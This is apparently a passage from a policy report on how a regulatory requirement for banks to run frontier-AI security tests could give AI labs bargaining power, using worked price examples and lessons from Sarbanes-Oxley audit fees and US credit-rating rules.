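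Deterrence also depends on what the government wants. A government that bans a model for security reasons, and regrets the harm to its allies, would be more careful if the harm were larger. But if it wants to put pressure on another country, a testing requirement would make its threat more effective by increasing the harm it could do. European regulators would have to judge which kind of government they were likely to face while the rule was in force, which could easily be longer than several governments last.

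## How much bargaining power would the labs gain?

A testing requirement would give a lab a lot of bargaining power if no other supplier could satisfy the rule, but much less if banks could comply by using a rival. A simple model of the price shows how large the difference could be.

### The most a bank would pay

A bank will not pay more for a year's testing than it would lose by going without, which is the value of the tests to the bank plus any penalty for not testing. Nor will it pay more than the price of the best rival that qualifies plus the cost of switching. The lower of these two amounts is the ceiling on the price:

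ceiling = min(value + penalty, rival's price + switching cost)

If no rival qualifies, the ceiling is simply the value plus the penalty.

Suppose the tests are worth $2 million a year to a bank, the penalty for not testing is $5 million, a rival lab charges $1.5 million for equally good tests, and switching would cost $0.4 million. These figures are invented to show how the four amounts interact.

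| | The bank can use a rival | The bank cannot use a rival |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | $1.9 million | $2.0 million |
| Testing requirement | $1.9 million | $7.0 million |

Without a requirement, the bank pays at most $1.9 million, because at any higher price it would move to the rival. A requirement doesn't change that limit as long as the rival qualifies, since the bank can still switch and avoid the penalty. With neither a rival nor a requirement, the bank would pay at most $2 million, because above that price it would stop testing. But if a requirement applies and no rival qualifies, the bank would pay up to $7 million.

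The danger is therefore a rule that prevents firms from using substitutes. A regulator could do that openly, by approving only one model, or accidentally, by setting a performance standard that only one model meets. Open-weight models would hold down the price only if the rule allowed firms to use them.

The bank would pay the extra $5 million to avoid the penalty, not for any additional security. This is a regulatory licence, the value a product has because it satisfies a rule, whatever its quality. The regulator controls its size by setting the penalty. Doubling the penalty to $10 million would persuade more banks to test, but it would also let a sole supplier charge up to $12 million.

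The price would usually be below the ceiling. If serving the bank costs the lab $0.5 million and the two sides settle halfway between that cost and the ceiling, the price is $1.2 million with a ceiling of $1.9 million and $3.75 million with a ceiling of $7 million. A lab might ask for less to avoid provoking the regulator. It could ask for much more if the penalty were the loss of a banking licence.

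Published prices give an idea of what a substitute is worth. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that running a full attack with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5 costs about a fifth as much as with Claude Mythos Preview. A bank whose regulator accepted either GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview could have threatened to use the cheaper GPT-5.5 when negotiating the price of Mythos Preview. It might not have been able to make that threat if the rule had required success on the AI Security Institute's long simulated attacks, where Mythos Preview did better.

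The model treats the rival's price as fixed, which is too optimistic when only two labs qualify. Each lab can charge its existing customers up to the other's price plus the switching cost, so when one raises its price, the other can too. Without a testing requirement, prices would have to stop rising at $2 million, when banks would give up testing, but a requirement could let them keep rising towards $7 million. Competition for new customers would push prices down, and a third qualifying lab would make the increases harder to sustain.

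### Why switching gets harder over time

A bank that wants to switch labs in the first year mainly has to get a second account approved and connect another model to its code. Switching takes more work after that, because engineers adjust the harness to suit the model's behavior, risk managers check the results and document for supervisors why they trust them, and staff learn which kinds of report are usually false alarms.

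A bank also builds up a record of the findings it has dismissed. Suppose it has dismissed 5,000 findings as harmless, and a new model reports them all again in different words. At half an hour each, rechecking them would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one specialist.

If all this adds $150,000 a year to the switching cost in the example, that cost reaches $1 million after four years, and the most the lab can charge when a rival also qualifies rises from $1.9 million to $2.5 million. Without a requirement, the bank would still stop testing once the price reached $2 million. So even a rule that several labs can satisfy could eventually let a lab charge its oldest customers more than the tests are worth to them.

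The labs' bargaining power may grow more slowly in practice. Labs replace their models every few months, so even a bank that stays with the same lab has to adjust its tools and recheck the results. Only the additional work of changing labs counts as a switching cost. Many customers also avoid long commitments. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Michael Levine, the finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks: "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space". A testing requirement would work against this caution, because supervisors like to compare results from year to year, which is easiest if the bank keeps the same supplier.

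### Terms other than price

A lab could use its bargaining power to limit its liability instead of raising its price, and a regulator that monitored only prices would miss this. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a bank pays $1.9 million a year for its tests, and one of them brings down its payment system at a cost of $30 million. With that cap, the bank would bear at least $28.1 million of the loss. If the chance of such an accident is 1% a year, the cap costs the bank about $281,000 a year on average, about the same as a 15% price rise.

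Labs have a legitimate reason to limit their liability. When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to list its shares, it told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That justifies refusing unlimited liability, but it is a much weaker reason for refusing to pay for a $30 million outage.

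Anthropic also told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, could lead customers to delay purchases, go without its products or demand extra contractual protections. Customers can demand these protections because they are free to leave. If only Anthropic's model satisfied a testing requirement, a bank would be much less likely to get them.

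Audit rights could worsen a bank's position. Under DORA, a bank's contracts for technology services that support important functions must let the bank and its supervisor inspect and audit the provider. If the compulsory tests counted as such a service and the only qualifying lab refused to be inspected, the bank would have to buy the tests but could not legally sign the contract. The lab could offer an independent certificate instead, and the supervisor would be under pressure to accept it.

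A lab's bargaining power also depends on its right to end a contract. Anthropic's terms for schools let the company end access at its sole discretion if it believes there is misuse. Large banks negotiate their own contracts and would resist such a clause. The clause would be a particular problem in security testing, because a firm building a working exploit against its own payment system looks much like one preparing an attack.

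The test results are also valuable, because a lab that learned from the flaws in a thousand firms' private code could train a better model than a rival that had seen only public code. If only one lab qualified, it could require customers to let it learn from their results, and the better model would help it remain the only lab that qualified. Customers who have a choice do object to how labs handle data. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists problems with data retention in Claude Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter.

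A lab can also decide who gets a new model first. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were already using or testing Anthropic's model in April. If firms had to test every quarter, early access would be worth paying for. So would guaranteed computing capacity in the last week of the quarter, when other firms would also be running tests. A lab could sell that priority as a separate service.

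Bundling is harder for outsiders to see. A lab could keep the price of the tests at $1.9 million but offer them only to banks that also used its models for customer service. A cloud company could likewise discount the compulsory tests for banks that moved more of their other systems to its platform. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in the company, supply its computing power and compete with it, as Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Anthropic has acknowledged that its deals with these companies could attract antitrust scrutiny, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

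### Influence over the rule itself

A lab would have some control over what counted as an adequate test. Under a rule tied to the best available model, the leading lab would decide when the requirement rose by choosing when to release its next model. Suppose it released a model in November that no rival matched until January, and banks signed their annual contracts in December. The lab would then charge those banks sole-supplier prices for a year because of a two-month lead.

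The labs say they restrict access to keep the models from attackers, but outsiders disagree about the restrictions. American Banker quotes Rob Thomas, a senior vice president at IBM, who argued in April that openness to outside scrutiny improves security more often than concealment does. The security company CrowdStrike, a founding member of Anthropic's programme, defended the restrictions. Both companies have a commercial interest, since IBM sells open-source software and CrowdStrike had privileged access. Whatever a lab's motive, restricting access also leaves banks with fewer qualifying suppliers.

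Regulators would need the labs' help to decide which tests were adequate, because the labs have the largest collections of recently discovered flaws and the staff who know how the models fail. Relying on them could bias the standard even if everyone acted honestly. Suppose a regulator builds an exam from 1,000 known flaws, and one lab has supplied 700 of them from its own model's past findings. That model will find nearly all 700 again and 60% of the other 300, for a score of about 88%. A rival model that is equally good at finding new flaws would find 60% of all 1,000. If the pass mark were 80%, a bank choosing between the two would have only one supplier.

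Independent testers reduce this danger. The UK's AI Security Institute designs its own exercises, and financial authorities already use its results; Aldasoro and colleagues based much of their comparison of models on those results. But the institute still depends on the labs for access to new models before or soon after release.

In listing documents quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), Anthropic complains that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny and stricter requirements than less open competitors face. But a lab whose disclosures shape requirements also has some influence over their content.

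No lab is publicly known to have asked regulators to make critical firms use frontier models, or to have argued against it. The labs' known lobbying concerns rules for the labs themselves. Anthropic told investors that it had advocated regulations and industry standards that could raise its costs and slow its growth. It also said it had supported political organisations and expected to continue. But Lansing notes that it opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, a weaker bill that became law.

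In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess the labs. The labs could pay these evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

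Even an evaluator on a fixed fee has a reason to please the lab if it hopes to be hired again. Credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate, have long had the same conflict of interest. If regulators relied on such evaluators to decide which models met a testing requirement, the leading lab would be paying the people who decided whether any competitor's model qualified.

Anthropic defended the draft bill as a set of "sensible policies" it had publicly advocated since June. Shakeel Hashim, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and thought it put the company's business interests ahead of safety. In *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026), published four days after the leak, Gold described the company as on the defensive.

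The episode shows that a lab can draft detailed legislation and put it before lawmakers without the public knowing, but it isn't evidence that any lab would lobby for compulsory testing, which customers would pay for rather than the labs. A company that supports rules restricting it may still oppose, or quietly welcome, a rule that brings it business.

A lab's financial incentive to lobby depends on how many firms the rule would cover. The ECB directly supervises about 110 banks. If each paid a sole supplier $5.1 million more a year, as in the example, the supplier would gain about $560 million. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so the gain would be less than 1% of its annual revenue at that rate, and hardly worth a political fight. If the rule covered 2,000 critical firms across several sectors and each paid the same increase, the gain would be about $10 billion,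 or 15% of that annual revenue, which would justify a great deal of lobbying.

### What would hold the labs back

Competition is the strongest check on the labs' bargaining power, and in 2026 it was working. In April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited by Axios. In June, OpenAI was considering price cuts as competition increased, according to Newcomer and Dotan (2026). By the third quarter, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI. Customers could move between the labs within months because no rule limited which models they could use.

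The cost of any given test has also been falling as cheaper models improve, but a bank's bill may not fall with it. If the price of a run halves and the regulator responds by asking for twice as many runs, the bank pays the same. The consultancy Forrester argues in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that AI use is still partly subsidised, and expects prices to tighten once Anthropic has public shareholders.

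Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs equaled 48% of its revenue in the second quarter, down from 251% in the first quarter of 2025. The company could therefore afford to give an important customer a discount, but it would have little reason to give one to a customer with no alternative supplier.

Large customers have some leverage. Fried reports that Anthropic's five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Few banks could spend as much. A bank that spent $10 million over those months would have provided about 0.03% of the company's revenue. A famous bank has more to offer through its endorsement, and Anthropic quoted JPMorgan Chase's head of information security when it launched Project Glasswing.

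The labs also need customers. According to Fried, many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no multi-year commitment, while the company has promised its computing suppliers over $600 billion, including minimum payments owed even if demand falls. Losing customers is therefore dangerous for Anthropic, which gives more bargaining power to any bank that can leave. A testing requirement would also be unusually attractive to the company, because it would guarantee some of the demand needed to cover those payments.

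Governments can push back in ways that no bank can. The Pentagon announced in June that it would stop relying on a single AI provider (Fortune, 2026), and the export order that month showed that Washington could shut a model down overnight. Curi (2026) also reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers had begun to see the industry's leaders as a political liability. But officials need the models too. In April, the US Treasury's technology team sought access to Mythos even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, American Banker reports. A government outside the United States would have less influence over an American lab.

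Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could also restrain it. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the public benefit written into its charter. That duty would let its directors charge less than the ceiling, but it would not give a bank any right to a lower price.

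### What happened to audit fees after Sarbanes-Oxley

American auditing provides a measured case of compulsory purchase from a few suppliers. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 required public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of their accounts, and to have their auditor give an opinion on those controls. Larger companies had to comply starting with financial years ending after mid-November 2004.

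The audit market had few suppliers. After the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, the four remaining giant firms audited about 78% of US public companies, which accounted for 99% of all public companies' sales, according to a 2003 report by the US General Accounting Office. Congress also required the firm that audited a company's accounts to examine the company's controls as part of the same engagement, so the company could not hire a cheaper specialist for the new work.

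The accounting researchers K. Raghunandan and Dasaratha Rama (2006) studied 660 manufacturing companies and found that the average audit fee in the first year was 86% higher than the year before, and the median was 128% higher. Companies whose auditors reported a serious weakness in their controls paid 43% more than the others.

Those increases reflect more than market power, because auditors did a great deal of additional work that a competitive market would have charged for. The regulator's instructions to auditors also mattered. In 2007 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the act had created to supervise auditors, replaced its first standard on internal controls with a shorter one that directed auditors to the riskiest areas. Critics had complained that the earlier standard led to too much testing.

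Banks would be in a somewhat better position than those companies if they could choose among several labs, but in a worse one if only one lab qualified, because the companies had at least four large audit firms to choose from. A public company also knew that its auditor would accept it as a customer. Still, the case shows how quickly bills can grow when many buyers must obtain a new service in the same year, and that weaker firms may pay the most. A bank with poorly maintained software would need more runs and more specialists to check the findings.

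### Why small firms would pay most

Some testing costs barely depend on a firm's size. The ESRB lists staff, dealings with regulators and licences for defensive tools among the fixed costs that weigh most heavily on firms with fewer resources.

Suppose every bank pays these fixed costs of $0.5 million a year, plus an amount for runs in proportion to how much code it has. A large bank with revenue of $50 billion spends $10 million on runs, and a small one with revenue of $50 million spends $0.1 million. The large bank's total of $10.5 million is 0.02% of its revenue. The small bank's total of $0.6 million is 1.2%, more than fifty times as large a share.

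The real gap in audit fees was smaller but still wide. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that public companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid $0.13. Most of the small companies did not yet need an auditor's opinion on their controls, so the new rule would have added to fees that were already about nine times as high relative to revenue. The economist Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which the rule applied and found that compliance reduced the market value of small firms, although they also reported their earnings more cautiously. Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's opinion in 2010.

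Small banks would also have fewer suppliers to choose from. If two labs satisfied a rule but only one admitted a small bank to its restricted programme, that bank would face the example's $7 million ceiling, while a large bank admitted by both would face $1.9 million. The penalty would presumably be lower for a small bank than in the example, which would reduce its ceiling, but it would still have only one supplier to negotiate with.

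Jim Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, which is a partner in Anthropic's programme. In April he warned against leaving the best security tools to "the few with the cash and the headcount". He was worried about the volunteers who maintain open-source software, but a savings bank with three security staff has much the same problem.

Small banks could buy together, and the ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes for sharing security costs to cover frontier models. A hundred small banks with one contract would spread the fixed costs and could threaten to move all their business to another lab, if one qualified. Because OpenAI bans sharing access, the banks would probably have to hire an approved testing company to work for all of them, and that company, rather than the banks, would then depend on the lab's approval.

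## What happened when regulators relied on credit ratings?

In 1936, American bank regulators began using a few private companies' credit ratings to decide which bonds a bank could hold. In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to stop, and one was still rewriting its rules in 2023. Economists and lawyers have studied this period closely, so it is the best available guide to regulatory reliance, meaning the use of a private company's product or judgement in a regulator's rules.

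A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A credit rating is a grade for how likely the borrower, called the issuer, is to repay it. On the best-known scale the grades start at AAA and fall through AA, A, BBB and BB. Investors call bonds rated BBB- or better "investment grade" and all lower ones "speculative" or "junk".

### From a reference book to a legal standard

John Moody published the first public ratings, of railroad bonds, in 1909 and sold them to investors in manuals. Poor's, Standard and Fitch were also publishing ratings by 1924. Investors who found the manuals useless could stop buying them. In 1936, as *The Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2010) describes, regulators barred banks from buying "speculative investment securities" and left the meaning of "speculative" to "recognized rating manuals". The rule named no company, but only those four published such manuals. A bank could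 no longer buy a low-rated bond, even if it had good reasons to trust it.

Other regulators copied the idea. State insurance regulators tied the capital an insurer needed (the owners' money that absorbs losses) to the ratings of the bonds it held. Federal pension regulators did something similar in the 1970s. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added ratings to its net capital rule, which sets the minimum capital of securities firms. SEC officials thought the phrase "recognized rating manuals" was too vague and feared that a bogus agency would sell AAA ratings to anyone. So they created a category called the "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" and immediately put Moody's, Fitch and Standard & Poor's (S&P, formed by a 1941 merger) in it.

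Other US financial regulators then adopted the SEC's category. In the early 1990s the SEC used it again to limit the short-term debt that money market funds could hold. Basel II, an international accord on bank capital, included three ways to calculate how much capital a bank needed, one of which used ratings.

Over the next 25 years the SEC recognised only four more agencies, and mergers had reduced the total to the original three by the end of 2000. White points out that the SEC never set formal criteria or explained why it accepted some applicants and refused others. The ratings business would probably have had few firms anyway, because reputation and scale matter so much in it. A few unrecognised agencies, such as Egan-Jones, survived by selling their opinions to investors, but they stayed small.

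In the early 1970s, the agencies also stopped charging investors and began charging the issuers whose bonds they rated. The reasons are uncertain, but White suggests three. Photocopiers had made it easy to share a rating manual without buying one, and the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 had made issuers keener to prove that they were safe. The rules may also have contributed, because many regulated institutions could not buy unrated bonds, so issuers were willing to pay for a rating.

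### What official recognition was worth

Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, argued that rating agencies were no longer mainly selling information but regulatory licences, meaning the legal privileges that a good rating brought to a bond. He thought the rules had removed the usual presumed check on agencies, that a run of bad ratings would damage their reputation and drive customers away. He proposed that regulators look at bond prices instead, since investors demand a higher interest rate when they doubt a borrower, and nobody has to buy that signal from an agency.

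The agencies' profits were consistent with the theory. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007. Demos, an American advocacy group, noted that Moody's had the highest profit margin of any company in the S&P 500 in five of the years between 2000 and 2007. But a boom in borrowing would also have raised its income, and high margins are common in businesses with few competitors.

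A rating informs investors and also affects which bonds regulators let some of them hold, and these two effects are hard to separate. Bond prices move when Moody's downgrades a company, but investors may have learned something from the downgrade, or the rules may have forced some of them to sell. White thinks it is still unclear what the large agencies add to the market.

Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, separated the effect of a rating's legal status from the effect of the information it contains. The Canadian agency DBRS was already rating bonds in the United States when the SEC recognised it in February 2003. Investors could read its ratings before and after that date, and only their legal status changed. After recognition, bond yields moved in the direction implied by the DBRS rating. An issuer's borrowing cost fell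 by 39 basis points (0.39 percentage points) for each notch by which DBRS rated it above the other recognised agencies. On a $500 million bond, that is $1.95 million a year.

The effect of SEC recognition came mainly from favorable DBRS ratings, which could make a bond acceptable under the rules. Recognition might also have made investors treat DBRS ratings as more informative, but then an unfavorable rating should have hurt an issuer about as much as a favorable one helped.

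A second test used Fitch's ratings. Almost every large American corporate bond had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, and some issuers paid Fitch for a third. Under the usual rules, a bond with two ratings was classified by the lower one, and a bond with three by the middle one. If S&P rated a bond just below investment grade and Moody's just above, the bond was junk. An investment-grade rating from Fitch made it investment grade, and a lower one left its classification unchanged.

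*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2012) examined why bond issuers added a Fitch rating to those from Moody's and S&P, using bonds from 2000 to 2008. About a quarter of the added ratings improved a bond's regulatory class. When Fitch broke a tie at the investment-grade boundary, the bond's yield was about 40 basis points lower if Fitch rated it investment grade. Away from that boundary, the study found no link between Fitch's ratings and yields. Adding Moody's and S&P ratings to Fitch's improved predictions of default within a year, but adding Fitch's ratings to theirs did not. Issuers were mostly paying for a better regulatory classification.

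### How the rules weakened the incentive to be accurate

A regulatory licence makes ratings more expensive and can also make them worse. The economists Marcus Opp, Christian Opp and Milton Harris explain how in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013). A simple example with invented figures shows the core of their argument.

An agency has 100 possible customers, of which 60 are sound. Investigating each one costs it $1,000. A sound issuer will pay $3,000 for a top rating that investors believe, plus an amount *r* for the legal privileges that come with it. An agency that investigates everyone and gives the top rating only to the sound issuers earns

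60 × ($3,000 + *r*) − 100 × $1,000 = $80,000 + 60*r*

If the agency skips the investigation and gives everyone the top rating, investors learn nothing from its ratings and won't pay for them. But all 100 issuers still want the legal privileges, so the agency earns 100*r*. The two strategies are equally profitable when *r* is $2,000, and above that the agency earns more by not investigating.

In the full model, a small privilege can make ratings more or less informative, but only a large one makes the agency give up investigating. This can happen even if the analysts are honest, because the agency's owners stop paying for work that no longer brings in money.

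Before 2008, the privileges were largest for mortgages. American banks had to hold capital worth 4% of the mortgages they owned, but only 1.6% of privately issued mortgage securities rated AA or better. A bank could exchange $100 million of mortgages for highly rated securities backed by similar loans and cut its required capital from $4 million to $1.6 million.

The agencies had other reasons to be lenient with mortgage securities. Thousands of companies and governments issued ordinary bonds, so no single customer could threaten an agency, but mortgage securities came from a few investment banks, each of which could take all its business elsewhere. The agencies also advised those banks on which mixtures of loans would earn which ratings. The securities were so complicated that outsiders seldom spotted a mistake. An agency that tightened its standards lost market share, as Moody's did in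 commercial mortgage securities in 2007.

The results were very bad. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) repackaged pieces of other debt, much of it mortgage securities. Of the CDO slices that S&P rated AAA between 2005 and 2007, 90% had lost that rating by the end of June 2009, and 80% had fallen below investment grade, to "junk". Among simpler AAA-rated home-loan securities from the same years, 63% had been downgraded and 52% had become junk. The official commission on the financial crisis called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings* (2017). In June 2007, just before the worst of the downgrades, S&P still said that its reputation mattered more to it than revenue.

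Scholars disagree about how much of this to blame on the rules. Coffee (2011), in *Ratings Reform*, puts more weight on issuers paying for their own ratings. There is good evidence that payment matters. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did between those dates, and that its ratings rose to Moody's level once it also charged issuers. The increase came only for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit. Issuers that pay may also share more private information, so part of the rise could have been justified.

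Investors also had reasons to tolerate inflated ratings. A fund manager whose rules allow only AAA bonds can earn more by buying a risky bond with an AAA rating. Charles Calomiris argued in a Manhattan Institute paper that demand from such investors was a cause of the bad ratings. Having investors pay for ratings does not remove the bias either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which ratings leaned towards the positions that paying clients already held, though less so where a company had sophisticated shareholders.

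The explanations are compatible. Customers of every kind wanted generous ratings, and under the rules a generous rating kept its legal value even after investors began to doubt it.

### More competitors did not reliably help

More competition is the obvious remedy for three protected companies. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested whether it improves ratings by following Fitch's growth. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third in 2007, and its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. If competition improved ratings, those of S&P and Moody's should have become more accurate where Fitch gained most.

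Credit ratings became less accurate. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings where Fitch was stronger, and their ratings explained bond yields less well. Where Fitch had a small share, junk-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade ones, compared with only 2.2 times where it had a large share. Becker and Milbourn suggest that S&P and Moody's had protected their reputations because they expected large future profits, and took less care as those profits shrank.

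Fitch might have grown in industries where default was becoming harder to predict. The pair checked whether accounting figures had also become worse predictors of default and found that they had not. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disagree in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, finding no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for hidden differences between industries. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* reports that from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave government bonds higher ratings after Fitch gained share but lower ratings after DBRS did.

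The evidence shows that a regulator cannot count on competition to make ratings more accurate, though it does not show that competition always harms accuracy. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, wrote in a 2007 memorandum that competition might penalise quality, according to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014). As a dominant firm, Moody's had an interest in saying so, but the agencies' customers did reward leniency.

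### Taking the ratings out again

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, gave federal agencies a year to find every rule that relied on credit ratings. Each agency then had to replace the ratings with whatever standard of creditworthiness it thought appropriate. In November 2010, the National Law Review listed some of the ideas under discussion, including risk grades from the regulators themselves, banks' own assessments under supervision, and an outside "financial assessor", which would have been another private party judging credit.

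The main replacements arrived slowly:

| What the ratings had decided | What replaced them | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which bonds a national bank may buy | The bank's own judgement that the issuer can meet its commitments | 2012 |
| Bank capital for packages of loans | A formula based on overdue loans and on the losses that other investors absorb first | 2013 |
| Capital of securities firms | The firm's own assessment under written procedures | 2013 |
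| Which short-term debt a money market fund may hold | The fund's own judgement that the risk is minimal | 2015 |
| Which bonds are exempt from certain limits on trading during a new issue | A calculated probability of default below 0.055% | 2023 |

The United States did remove the ratings, but it took thirteen years to carry out an instruction with a one-year deadline. The change also made its capital rules somewhat less precise. Under the American rules of 2013, a bank using the standard method needs as much capital for a loan to the strongest company as for one to a weak company. A European bank, which may still use ratings, needs only a fifth as much for a loan to a company rated AAA.

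Within two days of the act's signing, the rating agencies had forced the SEC to suspend one of its own rules. The act made the agencies legally liable for ratings that issuers quoted in offering documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. But an SEC rule required issuers of many asset-backed securities to disclose their ratings in those same documents, so these issuers could not lawfully sell their securities. Ford's lending arm postponed a sale. SEC staff then promised not to enforce the disclosure rule, at first for six months and later indefinitely.

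The Financial Stability Board asked all its members to do something similar in its October 2010 principles. It urged authorities to remove ratings from laws and rules wherever they could find a suitable alternative, and urged banks, especially large ones, to build their own capacity to judge credit. The board was particularly concerned about "cliff effects", in which one downgrade forces many institutions to sell the same bond at once.

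The EU followed in 2013 with a law that required financial firms to assess credit risk themselves and barred them from relying "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. The law also aimed to delete ratings from EU financial rules by 1 January 2020 if good alternatives existed. In 2016 the European Commission reported that it had found nothing that could replace them entirely. Ratings are still in the EU's capital rules for banks.

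Removing ratings from the rules was difficult partly because the people who had to comply liked the old system. When the SEC proposed removing ratings from some of its rules in 2008, 79% of commenters objected. A small bank could not afford a credit department, and a rating cost it nothing because the issuer had paid. A rating also gave a manager a defence if the bond later failed. Efing (2013) agreed with the objectors on different grounds, concluding from a model of bank regulation that society gains most if regulators keep the rating-based rules and discipline the rating agencies.

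Habits outside the law mattered at least as much. Pension funds had written "investment grade" into their charters, lenders had written it into loan contracts, and index providers used it to decide which bonds to include. Institutions with some ratings-based restriction held more than half of all corporate bonds. Section 939A bound only federal agencies, so private contracts and state insurance regulators' rules did not have to change, and these market norms stayed in place. *Limits of Dodd-Frank's Rating Agency Reform* (Hill, 2011) argues that rating agencies had not had to compete hard on quality because of such norms and government favour.

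The ratings market remained highly concentrated. Around 2010, White put the market shares at roughly 40% each for Moody's and S&P and 15% for Fitch. Those shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 3,400, almost twice the US threshold for high concentration. According to SEC staff's annual reports from the early 2020s, the three agencies still accounted for about 95% of outstanding ratings, even though the SEC had recognised seven more agencies between 2003 and 2008.

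### Where a testing requirement would resemble the rating rules

The closest parallel is how the SEC arrived at its list of rating agencies. The 1936 rule did not name particular agencies, but worry about sham ones later led to a closed category. A regulator who required "adequate" frontier-model testing would soon have the same worry, because vendors would offer cheap scans with a certificate attached. The easy answer would be an approved list, starting with the models already in use at the largest banks, much as the SEC started with the three agencies that everyone knew.

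Both markets have few suppliers. Four publishers met the description in 1936, and the European Systemic Risk Board counted two labs with comparable abilities in July 2026. Official recognition would add to the barrier that new labs already face from the cost of building a frontier model, as it did for new rating agencies that had to compete with established reputations.

The 39 basis points that Kisgen and Strahan measured give an idea of how large the effect of such a list could be. The SEC's decision alone meant that DBRS's opinion of a bond could save the issuer nearly $2 million a year. If a regulator approved one lab's model in March and an equally good one in September, the first lab could charge for having an approved model during those six months, on top of whatever its tests were worth.

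A testing rule might be easier to repeal than the rating rules were, because banks would have to pay for the tests and would complain about the price, whereas they got ratings free and defended them. But a passed test would also help protect a bank's board from blame after a breach, just as an AAA rating protected a fund manager, and boards might come to value that protection more than they resented the bill. Insurers and large customers could also start to require proof of an approved test in their contracts, and those requirements would remain after the rule was repealed.

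### Who pays and who reads the result

The rating agencies' clients wanted a high grade to show to other people. A bank that tests its own systems wants a strict test, at least in principle, because a missed flaw may later cost it millions. So the warning from credit ratings is considerably weaker when the bank uses the results itself, since a lenient test would mainly harm the bank.

The protection disappears if the main reader is a supervisor. The bank is then in the issuer's position, paying for an assessment of itself that will be read by someone with power over it. A bank that cannot keep up with repairs has reason to keep its tests shallow, and would also have reason to prefer the model that found fewer flaws.

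This can happen even if every lab is honest. White describes a model in which raters make unbiased errors but issuers pick the most flattering rating. Suppose that a bank's code contains 100 serious flaws and that any good AI model finds either 50 or 70 of them, with equal probability. A bank that uses the first model it tries will report 60 on average. One that tries two and submits the shorter list will report 55, and one that tries three, 52.5. Each additional supplier a bank tries makes its code look safer on paper, although no supplier has lowered its standards. White's model is a better analogy for the competition results than a corrupt agency is, and it is more worrying for a regulator who is counting on a third or fourth lab.

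A rule could avoid the problem by requiring banks to submit the combined findings of every test they run, though banks could respond by running fewer tests. The rule could also require evidence of repairs instead of a count of flaws.

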